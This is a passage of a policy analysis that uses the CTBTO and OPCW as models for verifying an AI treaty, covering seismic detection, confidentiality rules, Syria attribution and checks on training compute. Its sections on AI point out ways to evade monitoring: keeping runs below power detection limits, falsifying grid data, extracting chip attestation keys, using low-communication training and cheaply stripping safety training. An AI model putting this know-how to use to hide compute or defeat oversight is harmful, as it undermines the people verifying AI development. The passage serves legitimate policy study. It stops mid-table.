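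According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, software first looks for disturbances in each station's data, then groups signals from different stations that belong to the same event. Grouping them is difficult because the world typically has more than 100 earthquakes a day. The centre sends governments three lists of events before anyone has checked them. The first goes out by one o'clock. The second, by four, adds data from the auxiliary and infrasound stations, and the third, by six, adds any late data.

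Human analysts then examine every event on the third list. They discard false events, separate events the software merged, and look for any it missed. About half of the events remain, and the analysts publish them in the daily Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2025 the signatories' technical experts approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to prepare the analysts' starting list.

The last step, screening, is automatic. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces strong P-waves. An earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other and produces stronger S-waves, which are slower and shake the ground sideways. The software compares the strength of the two wave types and also checks the depth, because nobody can place a bomb 100 kilometres down. It then removes the events that look natural and lists the others in a separate bulletin.

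That bulletin lists far more than suspected nuclear tests. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, of the data centre, used 25 years of results to estimate how screening usually divides the events. It rules out 32 percent, lacks enough data on 19 percent, fails to rule out 14 percent and doesn't consider the other 35 percent because they are below magnitude 3.5. The reviewed bulletin has about 30,000 events a year, so the 14 percent alone comes to nearly 12 events a day.

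Radioactive evidence takes longer to collect. A particle station draws air through a filter for a day, waits a day for natural radioactivity to decay and then spends another day measuring what is left. Analysts use weather models to trace the air back to where it may have come from. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, so the CTBTO has put three mobile detectors in Japan to learn what levels are normal.

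### Equal data, separate judgements

Every signatory has a right to both the raw recordings and the centre's analysis. A government with one seismologist can get the same data as the United States, including recordings from stations in Russia and China. The centre distributes about 14 terabytes a year.

The secretariat reports when and where an event happened, how large it was and whether screening ruled it out as a possible nuclear test. The treaty leaves the final judgement on every event to governments, so the secretariat doesn't announce that a state has carried out a test. The treaty's protocol also provides for national event screening, in which the centre filters events by a government's own criteria.

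This arrangement suited countries with large seismic networks, which were reluctant to let an international official overrule their experts. It also protects the secretariat in Vienna, because a government angry about an accusation cannot seek to dismiss an official there for making it. The disadvantage is that governments can avoid an awkward conclusion by saying they are still studying the data.

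Equal access is also of little use to a country without trained analysts. In 2022 the CTBTO began a programme to help every signatory use the data. By the end of 2025, 17 countries had set up or revived a national data centre and 19 had received equipment. Countries without analysts still have to rely on a friendly government's interpretation of the signals, but they can ask someone else with the same recordings for a second opinion.

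Seismic recordings are unusually easy to share because they show little besides how the ground moved. A minute-by-minute record of a company's electricity use would be more sensitive, so an AI treaty probably couldn't copy the CTBTO's rule on raw data without exceptions.

### Tsunami warnings and research

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 220,000 people around the Indian Ocean. IMS stations had recorded the earthquake, but the CTBTO had no arrangement to send their data to tsunami warning centres. It has since made agreements with 22 countries, most recently Cuba and Peru in 2025.

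Scientists can also apply for free access to particular data. At the end of 2025 there were 28 such contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries, which is few users for a network with hundreds of stations. The International Seismological Centre in Britain offers tools for working with the reviewed bulletin, but only to states that belong to the treaty. Wider access would let more independent seismologists check a government's claim about a suspicious event.

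The civil uses give agencies outside the foreign ministry a reason to defend the network, since a warning centre may need the data several times a year even if a nuclear test never happens. These uses also help answer the signatories who argue that full maintenance can wait until the treaty is in force.

Civilian uses of the monitoring data, such as tsunami warnings, seem to have had only a modest political effect. The signatories chose a budget for 2026–27 that doesn't rise with inflation, and in August 2026 the network's head, Floyd, appealed for money in a newspaper article, *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*. Tsunami warnings haven't brought any of the nine missing ratifications. An AI network could try to build similar support, perhaps by helping grid operators forecast demand from data centres.

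### North Korea and the detection limit

Seismologists measure an explosion's P-waves as a body-wave magnitude, written mb. For a well-contained explosion in hard rock, a common formula relates it to the yield *Y*, in thousands of tonnes of TNT:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(*Y*)

At the network's detection limit of 500 tonnes, *Y* is 0.5 and its logarithm is about −0.30, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.23, or about 4.2. A tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude. Solving the formula for *Y* gives the yields below for North Korea's six tests.

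| Test | Magnitude | Yield from the formula | Radioactive gas that the network linked to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 340 tonnes | Xenon-133 at Yellowknife, Canada, about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1,200 tonnes | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4,000 tonnes | Two forms of xenon at Takasaki, Japan, about eight weeks later |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 2,900 tonnes | None |
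| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7,400 tonnes | None |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160,000 tonnes | None |

These yields are rough, and most published estimates are higher, probably in part because North Korea buried its devices deeper than the explosions used to derive the formula, which weakens the signal. The network detected the 2006 test even though it was below magnitude 4.2, because the 500-tonne detection limit applies only to the places the network covers worst.

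Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive traces can prove that the explosion was nuclear. The network found such traces after two of North Korea's six tests. After the 2013 test, the gas escaped so late that less than a thousandth of the xenon-133 had not yet decayed. The lack of traces after the other four tests mattered little because North Korea announced every test, and the largest explosion was equivalent to 160,000 tonnes of conventional explosive, more than anyone could plausibly have placed under a mountain. It would be much harder to contradict a government that denied a small test.

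### What the CTBTO said about China and Russia

The American accusation that China tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 concerns a much weaker signal. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026. Floyd responded the same day that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test.

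Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the exact time and a magnitude of 2.75. That day CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said the data could not establish their cause. This was compatible with the organization's earlier statement, which was easy to mistake for a finding that nothing had happened.

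The recording came from a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. Yeaw said the signal was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found strong P-waves in it, as an explosion would produce. But NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak and came from only one station, so a natural event was still possible (Connecticut Public, 2026).

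The CTBTO also published estimated coordinates for the two events, about 60 kilometres apart. The gap may only reflect how poorly one station can locate such a weak signal, but it would still have been a problem for an on-site inspection, whose area can be at most 50 kilometres across.

By the formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT. That figure is uncertain because the formula is based on much larger explosions, and an error of 0.2 in the magnitude would change the yield by a factor of nearly two. The US government says that China disguised the test by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of its energy reaches the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 American scientific report that decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in rock. China's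 past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a five-tonne signal could come from a device of roughly 100 to 200 tonnes.

The shared data limited the dispute to the cause of the signal, about which the United States and China still disagree. The United States could not invent a signal, because other governments had the same recording, and China could not plausibly claim that the station had recorded nothing.

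Trump's 2025 accusation against Russia gave the CTBTO even less to examine, because it named no date or place. But the network is becoming more sensitive. Floyd told Chernenko that it can already detect explosions of 500 tonnes, half the size it was designed to detect, and that this limit will probably fall further.

Governments are also working on detection separately. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion in a tunnel. Recordings of such blasts would be more useful to the other signatories if the United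 States gave them to the CTBTO.

### A proposal from Uppsala

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposed an AI treaty organization with institutions like the OPCW's and a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would follow up on anything unusual.

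The proposal is based on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International inspectors appear in 47.4 percent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties but only 4.9 percent of those in bilateral ones, where the two parties usually inspect each other. International inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

These percentages fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and three of 61 bilateral ones. The numbers are small, and a few organizations such as the IAEA probably account for much of the pattern. The pattern shows what negotiators have usually chosen, but it is weaker evidence that the same choice would work for AI.

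*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a study by Wan, Tefera and colleagues from the same research sprint, covers 128 agreements since 1817. It found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The kind of treaty that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want would be unusual even in arms control.

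Article IV of the CTBT already contains a multilateral ban on interfering with other states' satellites and sensors, although all ten such clauses in the database are bilateral. An AI treaty could copy this ban to protect countries that watch data centres from orbit.

### What a training run looks like from outside

The limit in the drafts from people close to MIRI is a good test of the Uppsala network. In a real training run, an H100 chip may average only 40 percent of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, a thousand chips would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days and draw roughly 1.4 megawatts.

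| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 0.14 MW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 MW |

Every run in the table uses about 970 megawatt-hours, equivalent to about 840 tonnes of TNT. That is more than the smallest explosion the CTBTO can detect anywhere in the world. But a nuclear device releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, which a tester cannot slow down, while an AI developer can spread the same energy over a month or a year.

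A load of 1.4 megawatts is also ordinary. Ten fast electric-car chargers can draw more. The utility would know about it, but a steady load of that size could belong to a factory or a hospital. Ansari reports that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. This one would give off about as much heat as noon sunshine delivers to 1,400 square metres of roof, and much of it would leave as warm air. The 125 servers would fit in a room with about 32 racks, so satellite images would probably show nothing remarkable.

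| Feed in the proposed network | What it could show about the 1,000-chip run | Could another country check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-grid data | A steady load of 1.4 MW | Hardly, for a load this small |
| Chip-export records | The delivery of 125 servers, if nobody smuggled them | Yes, by comparing the exporter's and importer's records |
| Cloud-service data | About 694,000 chip-hours of rental, but nothing if the developer owns the chips | Only if the cloud company is foreign |
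| Voluntary readings | Whatever the operator chooses to send | No |

The last column shows the main difference from the CTBTO. Russia can't prevent stations in Kazakhstan or Norway from recording an explosion on its territory. But a government that hid a training run could also make its utility withhold or falsify the meter readings, and no foreign station could provide a check. Chip-export records are the exception, because two countries hold them.

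Meters built into the chips would give better evidence than any of these feeds. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner, who can reach them through the chip's own software. He cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half years at the earliest. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would have dropped about 420-fold by then, and the 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in under two hours.

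A network would be much better at finding very large projects. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts for more than nine months. It would need a substation, a large cooling plant and a building that satellites can photograph. A government would struggle to hide such a site from its rivals, even if it falsified its own grid data.

An AI secretariat could state its detection limit in megawatts, as the CTBTO does in tonnes of TNT. Even if the network could find every undeclared site that used more than 20 megawatts, a hidden site just below that limit could hold about 14,000 chips and reach 10^24 FLOP in two days. The network could therefore support a ban on undeclared giant data centres, but it could not enforce the drafts' limit on training. The chip-export records would be the most useful part of the Uppsala network for enforcing that limit.

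## Protecting state and company secrets

An inspectorate that monitored data centres closely would hold a lot of information worth stealing. The OPCW has faced this problem at chemical plants and arms depots since 1997. Its basic rules for protecting confidential information are in the CWC's Confidentiality Annex, which is online as the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. OPCW (2017) sets out the longer policy that members have built on the annex.

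The simplest protection is to collect less information. OPCW inspectors may ask only for what they need. They may not write down unrelated things they happen to see, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. They must ask the host's staff to take any photographs, and each side keeps a copy. Plans and process diagrams that inspectors need at only one plant can stay there in a locked cabinet, so they can't be stolen from the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

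### Who classifies and who reads

A government that gives the OPCW confidential information decides its classification level. If the government forgets to mark a document, the Director-General assigns a provisional level and consults the government. When OPCW staff write a document, the author proposes a level and the Director-General makes the final decision.

| Level | Harm that a leak could do | Typical contents |
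|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and test results, process flow diagrams, lists of customers and the amounts they bought |

A yearly declaration to the OPCW can have any of the three classification levels. If inspectors learn something sensitive and the host doesn't specify a level, they must treat it as Highly Protected. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the government that supplied the information sets an end date, and the secretariat can't lower it without that government's written consent. The policy forbids governments from using secrecy to conceal a violation.

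A document's confidentiality level determines how carefully people must handle it, not who may read it. Secretariat employees see only what their duties require, regardless of seniority. The secretariat records each time someone opens a confidential file. It must also tell a government at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see information about that country. Governments can refuse individual inspectors.

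Every OPCW member routinely receives every other member's declarations, whatever their confidentiality level, because each has a right to judge whether the rest are complying. A British company's figures can therefore reach 192 foreign governments. Under the confidentiality policy, each government is expected to protect the figures about as well as its own comparable secrets, and the Director-General can ask how it does so.

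If each of the 192 governments receiving a file had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 85 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would still be about 17 percent. Chemical companies can accept this risk partly because their declarations contain little detail. An AI treaty could send all members the figures for buildings and chips but keep plans for individual training runs inside the secretariat. Members would then have to trust the secretariat's assessment of those plans, which some members would dislike.

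### When somebody leaks

The Confidentiality Annex forbids staff from disclosing what they learn at work, even after they leave, and sets no end date. Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers the job and the five years after it. After that, the Annex still applies, but the OPCW probably has a weaker case against someone who discloses secrets.

Five years of secrecy would be long enough for most AI training methods, which go out of date quickly. The greater danger is that an inspector leaves for a competitor and uses his knowledge there without handing over any documents. An AI treaty should therefore also make inspectors wait a year or two before working for a company they have inspected.

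The Director-General must investigate if there are good grounds to suspect a leak or if a member alleges one, and must report on progress if the investigation takes longer than three months. The Director-General can suspend an employee in the meantime. The people directly involved get the full report, and other members can ask for a version without the secrets. The Director-General can discipline current staff. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again or a cut in benefits such as their provident fund, the organization's savings scheme. For a serious breach that has done damage, the Director-General can also lift the person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

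After documents about the Syrian town of Douma leaked in 2019, the OPCW brought in outside investigators. But its confidentiality policy still makes the Director-General personally responsible for any investigation, which can create a conflict of interest when the leak embarrasses the Director-General. An AI treaty could require outside investigators in such cases and have them report directly to the council.

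A member that is unhappy with the result can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people, four from each region, who serve in a personal capacity. They include specialists in law, industry and data security. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a non-binding report, although two governments in dispute can agree beforehand to accept its decision. The commission held its 26th annual meeting in May 2024 (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*), but it seems never to have had a dispute to settle. This may mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, or that victims of leaks don't notice them or prefer to complain quietly. A company can't bring a case itself and has to persuade its government to do so.

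### Testing a sample without learning the recipe

A chemical sample can reveal a lot about the plant it came from. Inspectors usually test samples with a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. In the chromatograph, gas carries the sample through a long, thin, heated tube, and different chemicals come out at different times. The spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each chemical and weighs the pieces, which gives a distinctive pattern. An analyst who saw all the patterns could identify the solvents, impurities and by-products, and from those perhaps work out the production process.

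The software therefore has a blinded mode. It compares each pattern with a library of known chemical weapons and related chemicals and shows the inspectors only the matches. If the sample contains 200 chemicals and none of them is in the library, the inspectors learn only that there was no match. The host can let them see more if a match needs explaining.

Blinded software protects secrets, but it can't find a poison that is missing from its library. It would have missed Novichok agents before anyone added them. Open testing would give inspectors a chance to notice an unfamiliar compound that resembles a nerve agent. The blinded mode therefore suits routine visits, where the company is not under suspicion, better than challenge inspections.

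If inspectors need a laboratory, the convention requires them to use at least two that the OPCW has approved. But in 1997 the US Senate made its consent to the convention conditional on a promise that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad, and Congress made the ban law the following year. American companies had worried that foreign chemists would study their products.

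The ban on sending samples abroad makes it harder for the United States to prove its innocence. If inspectors took samples at an American site under suspicion, they could test them only with their own portable equipment or in laboratories on American soil. A government that distrusts Washington would have no reason to believe those laboratories, even if their chemists were honest. Other members could also cite the American ban to justify keeping their own samples at home. In the Salisbury case, by contrast, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples and send them to laboratories the OPCW had chosen, which made the finding much harder to dismiss as a British invention.

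The condition has mattered little so far, because the OPCW carries out only a few sampling missions a year and no state has requested a challenge inspection. It would matter most in serious cases, which are rare.

### Lighter rules for the CTBTO

The CTBTO has fewer secrets to protect, because seismic recordings are not very sensitive. Signatories get all the data, but the secretariat doesn't publish the full stream. A host country can publish recordings from its own station, so some of the data are public anyway. The secretariat can also describe an event to the public, as it did in February 2026 with the two small tremors near the Chinese test site.

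An on-site inspection would collect much more sensitive material, such as aerial photographs and soil samples from a military area, so the test-ban treaty's protocol has separate rules for inspections. The inspected state would see the draft report and have 48 hours to mark anything it considers unrelated to the treaty. The Director-General would leave out the marked material where possible before sending the report to all parties. CTBTO staff and experts from the signatories are still drafting the detailed procedures, which the first Conference would have to approve.

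### Spies outside and inside

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, its Russian counterpart, next to the OPCW's headquarters. TRT World's *Netherlands says thwarted Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the men had parked a hired car at the hotel next door, with its boot facing the OPCW and an antenna hidden in the back. They planned to intercept the OPCW's wireless traffic and its staff's login codes. The Dutch expelled them, and the head of the intelligence service said the attempt had not breached the OPCW's security (DutchNews, 2018).

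The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* notes that the OPCW was working on the Salisbury poisoning at the time and was about to analyse the attack on Douma. Dutch officials said they didn't know whether the operation was connected with Salisbury. The men had also planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory tests samples for the OPCW, so an inspectorate's secrets need protection at its contractors too.

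The public heard nothing until 4 October, almost six months later, when the Dutch government identified the men at a press conference. The OPCW thanked the Netherlands the same day and said that it had seen more cyber activity since early that year (OPCW, 2018). Russia accused the West of "spy mania".

On 14 April, the day after the Dutch caught the four men, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly quoted what he called confidential results from the Spiez laboratory on the Salisbury samples. He said the laboratory had found BZ, which Western armies had once stocked. The OPCW answered that it had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratories' work. Lavrov had disclosed a confidential result and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Under the confidentiality policy, the Director-General would take a breach by a government to the Executive Council, where Russia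 then had a seat.

Another organization in The Hague, the International Criminal Court, was hacked in 2023. In September, within about a week of noticing the problem, it announced that it had detected unusual activity in its computer systems. A month later it called the attack targeted and sophisticated and said that the evidence pointed to espionage, but it named no culprit. The court's prompt disclosure is the better example for an AI secretariat, because a company whose secrets may have leaked needs to know quickly. A treaty could require the secretariat to tell the governments and companies concerned within 72 hours.

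Inspectors can spy as well as be spied on. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. The reports seemed to confirm Iraq's long-standing accusations of spying and badly damaged the inspection commission, which the Security Council replaced that December. An AI secretariat would need both American and Chinese engineers, and each government would expect the other's engineers to report home.

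### What an AI developer would want to hide

An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A company would also protect its training methods, such as the mix of data, the settings and the tricks that make a run cheaper. Its customers, who may include banks and hospitals, have their own data on the same machines. Governments would hide which models their armed forces use and how many chips they reserve for them. Even electricity readings could be sensitive, since a sudden rise at a military data centre might reveal an operation.

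These secrets differ greatly in size. Suppose, as before, that a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A device that gave inspectors only one yes-or-no answer per second would need about 500,000 years to reveal the weights. A useful training trick may fit into a paragraph, which an inspector could memorize. Limiting how much data leaves the building therefore protects weights well but does little to protect training methods.

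Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a method if inspectors may ask whatever they like. For example, 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find a company's secret setting if it is a whole number between one and a million, because each question halves the range. The treaty would have to fix the list of questions in advance, just as the blinded software's library is fixed.

### Questions with a yes-or-no answer

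Nuclear experts have worked for decades on ways to verify weapons without revealing their design. Britain and Norway built a trial device that measured a radioactive object behind a barrier and showed a green light if the object matched an agreed description of weapons plutonium, and a red light if it didn't. The inspectors never saw the measurement itself, because it could reveal a bomb's design. It is hard to build a device that both sides trust. The host fears that it secretly stores the data, and the inspectors fear that the host has made it always show green.

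An AI inspectorate would meet the same problem with each check in this table. The last column describes the research of 2025 and 2026.

| Question | How to answer it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that the operator logged? | Compare its hash with the one on file | Works today |
| Did the logged code and data produce it? | Repeat part of the training on a sealed computer at the site | Works in principle; rival states have not tested it on a large model |
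| Did the run stay under the limit? | The company supplies a mathematical proof | Far too slow for large models |
| Is this chip running approved software? | The chip signs a statement | On sale, but an owner can defeat it |
| Could these chips have trained a large model together? | Limit the connections between groups of chips | Simple parts, but no treaty system exists |

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that shows a computation was done correctly without revealing the data used. In principle, a company could prove that it had trained a model within the limit while hiding both the training text and the resulting model. In 2024 cryptographers presented Kaizen, a system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with ten million parameters. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step of a trillion-parameter model would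 take almost three years, and training takes many thousands of steps. The proof would also cover only the run that the company chose to report.

Chips that can certify the software they run are much closer to use. In a protected mode, an Nvidia H100 can sign a statement about its software using a secret key inside the chip. Cloud customers already use this to make sure that the owner of a data centre can't read their data. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment worth less than $1,000 to extract the equivalent keys from its main processor, and then defeat the protection of the Nvidia chips too. A government that wanted to cheat would always have physical access to its own servers. The method is therefore better at protecting customers' data from the owner of a data centre than at preventing the owner from cheating on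 a treaty.

Limits on connections look the most promising for military sites, because inspectors could check the cables without asking what the chips are for. In ordinary training of a large model, the chips exchange updates to all the parameters at every step, whereas an answer to a user's question takes a few kilobytes. If the treaty divided the chips into groups of 32 and let each group send ten megabits a second to the outside, the groups would have plenty of capacity for text. But if each training step required sending two terabytes, one step would take 18.5 days and a run of 100,000 steps would take about 5,000 years. One group working alone at 40 percent of peak speed would need two and a half years to reach the drafts' ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

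But developers can reduce the traffic. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a training method, DiLoCo, that needed 500 times less communication in tests on models far smaller than this one. With that reduction, the run would take ten years instead of 5,000, and compressing the updates could shorten it further. A site that generated video would also need a faster connection. The limit would therefore need regular review, and inspectors would have to search for hidden cables.

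The same limit would protect the company, because a thief inside the network would also need 18.5 days to send out the weights. The AI developer Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, for this reason.

In 2025, Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and colleagues described six broad ways to verify an AI agreement and proposed using several at once, so that one failure would not ruin the system. They acknowledged that developers still had to build many of the tools or test them against serious attackers. In 2026 a secretariat could have started with hashes, serial numbers and sealed computers on site, but to prove there was no secret run, it would have needed to see things that companies and armies want to hide.

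### Why a leaked model is worse than a leaked diagram

Someone who steals the flow diagram of a chemical plant still needs reactors, trained staff, raw materials that other governments monitor, and probably a few years to build the plant. The diagram saves them some research, and the owner keeps its factory and customers.

A weight file is closer to the factory's whole output. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s rented at $2.50 an hour costs about $170 million at the chips' real-world speed, excluding failed experiments and salaries. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on 32 rented chips for about $80 an hour, and could also remove its safeguards. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 on extra training to undo most of the safety training in a published model with 70 billion parameters.

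If a model's weights leak, nobody can recall the copies. A company whose chemical process leaks can sue a competitor that builds a plant based on it, but ten thousand strangers may have copies of a model. A leak could also defeat the purpose of the treaty. If an agency lost the weights of the strongest model, states that had refused to join would gain its abilities, and a developer could use the weights as the starting point for a forbidden training run. The closest chemical comparison would be a leak of tested instructions for making a nerve agent, together with a free supply of the agent.

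The harm from stolen model weights depends on what is already public. Several companies publish the weights of some of their models, and the theft of a model weaker than those would do little harm except to its owner. A secretariat should therefore concentrate its protection on the few models that are clearly ahead of the published ones. It should never hold a copy of their weights in its own building.

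### Who would pay

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret through an inspector can't claim damages from the organization. The inspector also has immunity unless the Director-General lifts it. The company can ask its own government for help. The US law implementing the convention goes further than most and allows claims for damages against the US government for harm that OPCW inspectors cause.

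Members had a practical reason to exempt the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, since one large claim could have bankrupted it. The training run alone cost $170 million, roughly twice the OPCW's yearly budget, and a court might value the lost business at many times that. An AI secretariat could not pay such a sum either, so a treaty that merely copied the OPCW's confidentiality annex would leave the loss with the company. AI companies would have a strong argument against joining on those terms.

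A better rule would be for each member government to promise to compensate companies on its territory for leaks by inspectors, since it decided to let the inspectors in. Members could share large losses through a common fund, contributing in proportion to the computing power they declare. If an investigation showed that a government had stolen the data, that government should repay the fund, although it would probably deny the theft.

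Any such scheme also has to establish where a leak came from. A company's own employees or ordinary hackers could be responsible, but the company would have an interest in blaming the inspectors, because it would get money from the fund only if they were at fault. The access records would help, as they do at the OPCW. The strongest defence would be to give inspectors only hashes and yes-or-no answers, because nobody could then plausibly accuse them of leaking the weights.

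## Establishing what happened and naming who did it

If a model leaked, an AI secretariat would have to establish what had happened and then who was responsible. The OPCW has the same two tasks when somebody uses poison gas, but for most of its history its members let it do only the first. The second, which diplomats call attribution, has divided the members more than any other part of the organization's work.

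### Three bodies for Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs known as Ghouta. Reports of chlorine attacks followed within months, and in 2014 Director-General Üzümcü set up the Fact-Finding Mission. Its staff interview witnesses, study medical records and have samples tested. They then report whether somebody used a chemical weapon, but they are not allowed to say who. For example, the mission could report that a chlorine cylinder had hit a town, but not whose aircraft had dropped it.

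In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, filled this gap by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The UN and the OPCW ran it together, and it could name the people, groups or governments behind any attack that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely. It blamed the Syrian armed forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian government for the sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also blamed Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas.

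The mechanism needed the Security Council to renew its mandate. Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism published its finding on Khan Shaykhun, and blocked further attempts in November. Russia said the investigation was flawed, partly because the investigators had not visited the town. The Fact-Finding Mission continued its work, but nobody had the authority to use its findings to identify who was responsible.

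Supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW's Conference, where Russia has no veto. After the attacks in Salisbury and Douma in spring 2018, eleven members asked for a special session, and Britain and 30 other countries proposed a decision. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Üzümcü had argued in London that "willful defiance of a valued norm" should not go unchallenged. On 27 June 2018 the Conference rejected five amendments and adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI.

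The decision received 82 votes, easily passing the required two-thirds of yes and no votes, which was 71 of 106. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 votes and failed. Russia emphasized that 111 of the 193 members had not supported it.

*Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018) directs the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission finds that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had not issued a report on the case (paragraph 10). Its provision for the rest of the world is weaker. If a member is investigating an attack on its own territory and asks for help, the Director-General can provide experts to help identify the perpetrators (paragraph 20).

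The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team to carry out paragraph 10, and the team began work in June 2019.

| Body | Years | Created by | Could it name culprits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission | Since 2014 | The Director-General, with Syria's agreement | No |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015–17 | UN Security Council | Yes |
| Investigation and Identification Team | Since 2019 | OPCW Conference | Yes, for Syria |

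### How the team reaches a finding

The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), shows how the team works. On 1 October 2016 a yellow gas cylinder hit the rocks above a cave system near a hospital in Kafr Zeita, a town in Hama province. Chlorine escaped and injured 35 people whom the team could name. The Syrian government of the time denied using chemical weapons anywhere.

The investigators considered four explanations. An aircraft might have dropped the cylinder, or somebody might have fired it from the ground. The government's enemies might have released a chemical and planted an old cylinder beside it, or planted an empty cylinder and had actors pretend to be ill.

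The damage to the cylinder was the best evidence against staging. A ballistics expert calculated that it had hit the ground at about 120 metres a second. The ridge of the valley is at most 30 metres above the floor, and an object that falls 30 metres lands at about 24 metres a second, so pushing the cylinder off the ridge could not have caused the damage. More than 40,000 simulated drops left only three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or a plane below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

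The chemical evidence was also consistent with gas escaping from the top of the cylinder, because the rust on its neck held seven times as much chloride as the rust on its body. In photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack, the broken brass valve was red-brown. Chlorine gas turns brass this colour by stripping out its zinc, and a layer of corrosion later hides the colour. Because the colour was still visible, the investigators ruled out a cylinder left over from an earlier attack.

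The investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder while under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces. Their case for the unit's role rests partly on their own earlier work, because the cylinder resembled ones from two attacks they had already attributed to the Tiger Forces. Anyone who rejects those earlier findings will find this part of the case less convincing, but the evidence that the cylinder fell from the air does not depend on them.

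The standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal courts. In practice the team applied a stricter test than the phrase suggests, because it also looked for other plausible explanations of the evidence and found none.

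The work lasted from March 2024 to December 2025. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and hired nine outside experts. It can't compel anyone to help, and the Assad government never let it into Syria. No Syrian government gave it documents until September 2025, nine months after Assad had fled.

The table covers all five reports. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the first report, and Arab News describes the fourth.

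| Attack | Chemical | Harm reported | Whom the team named | Time until the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
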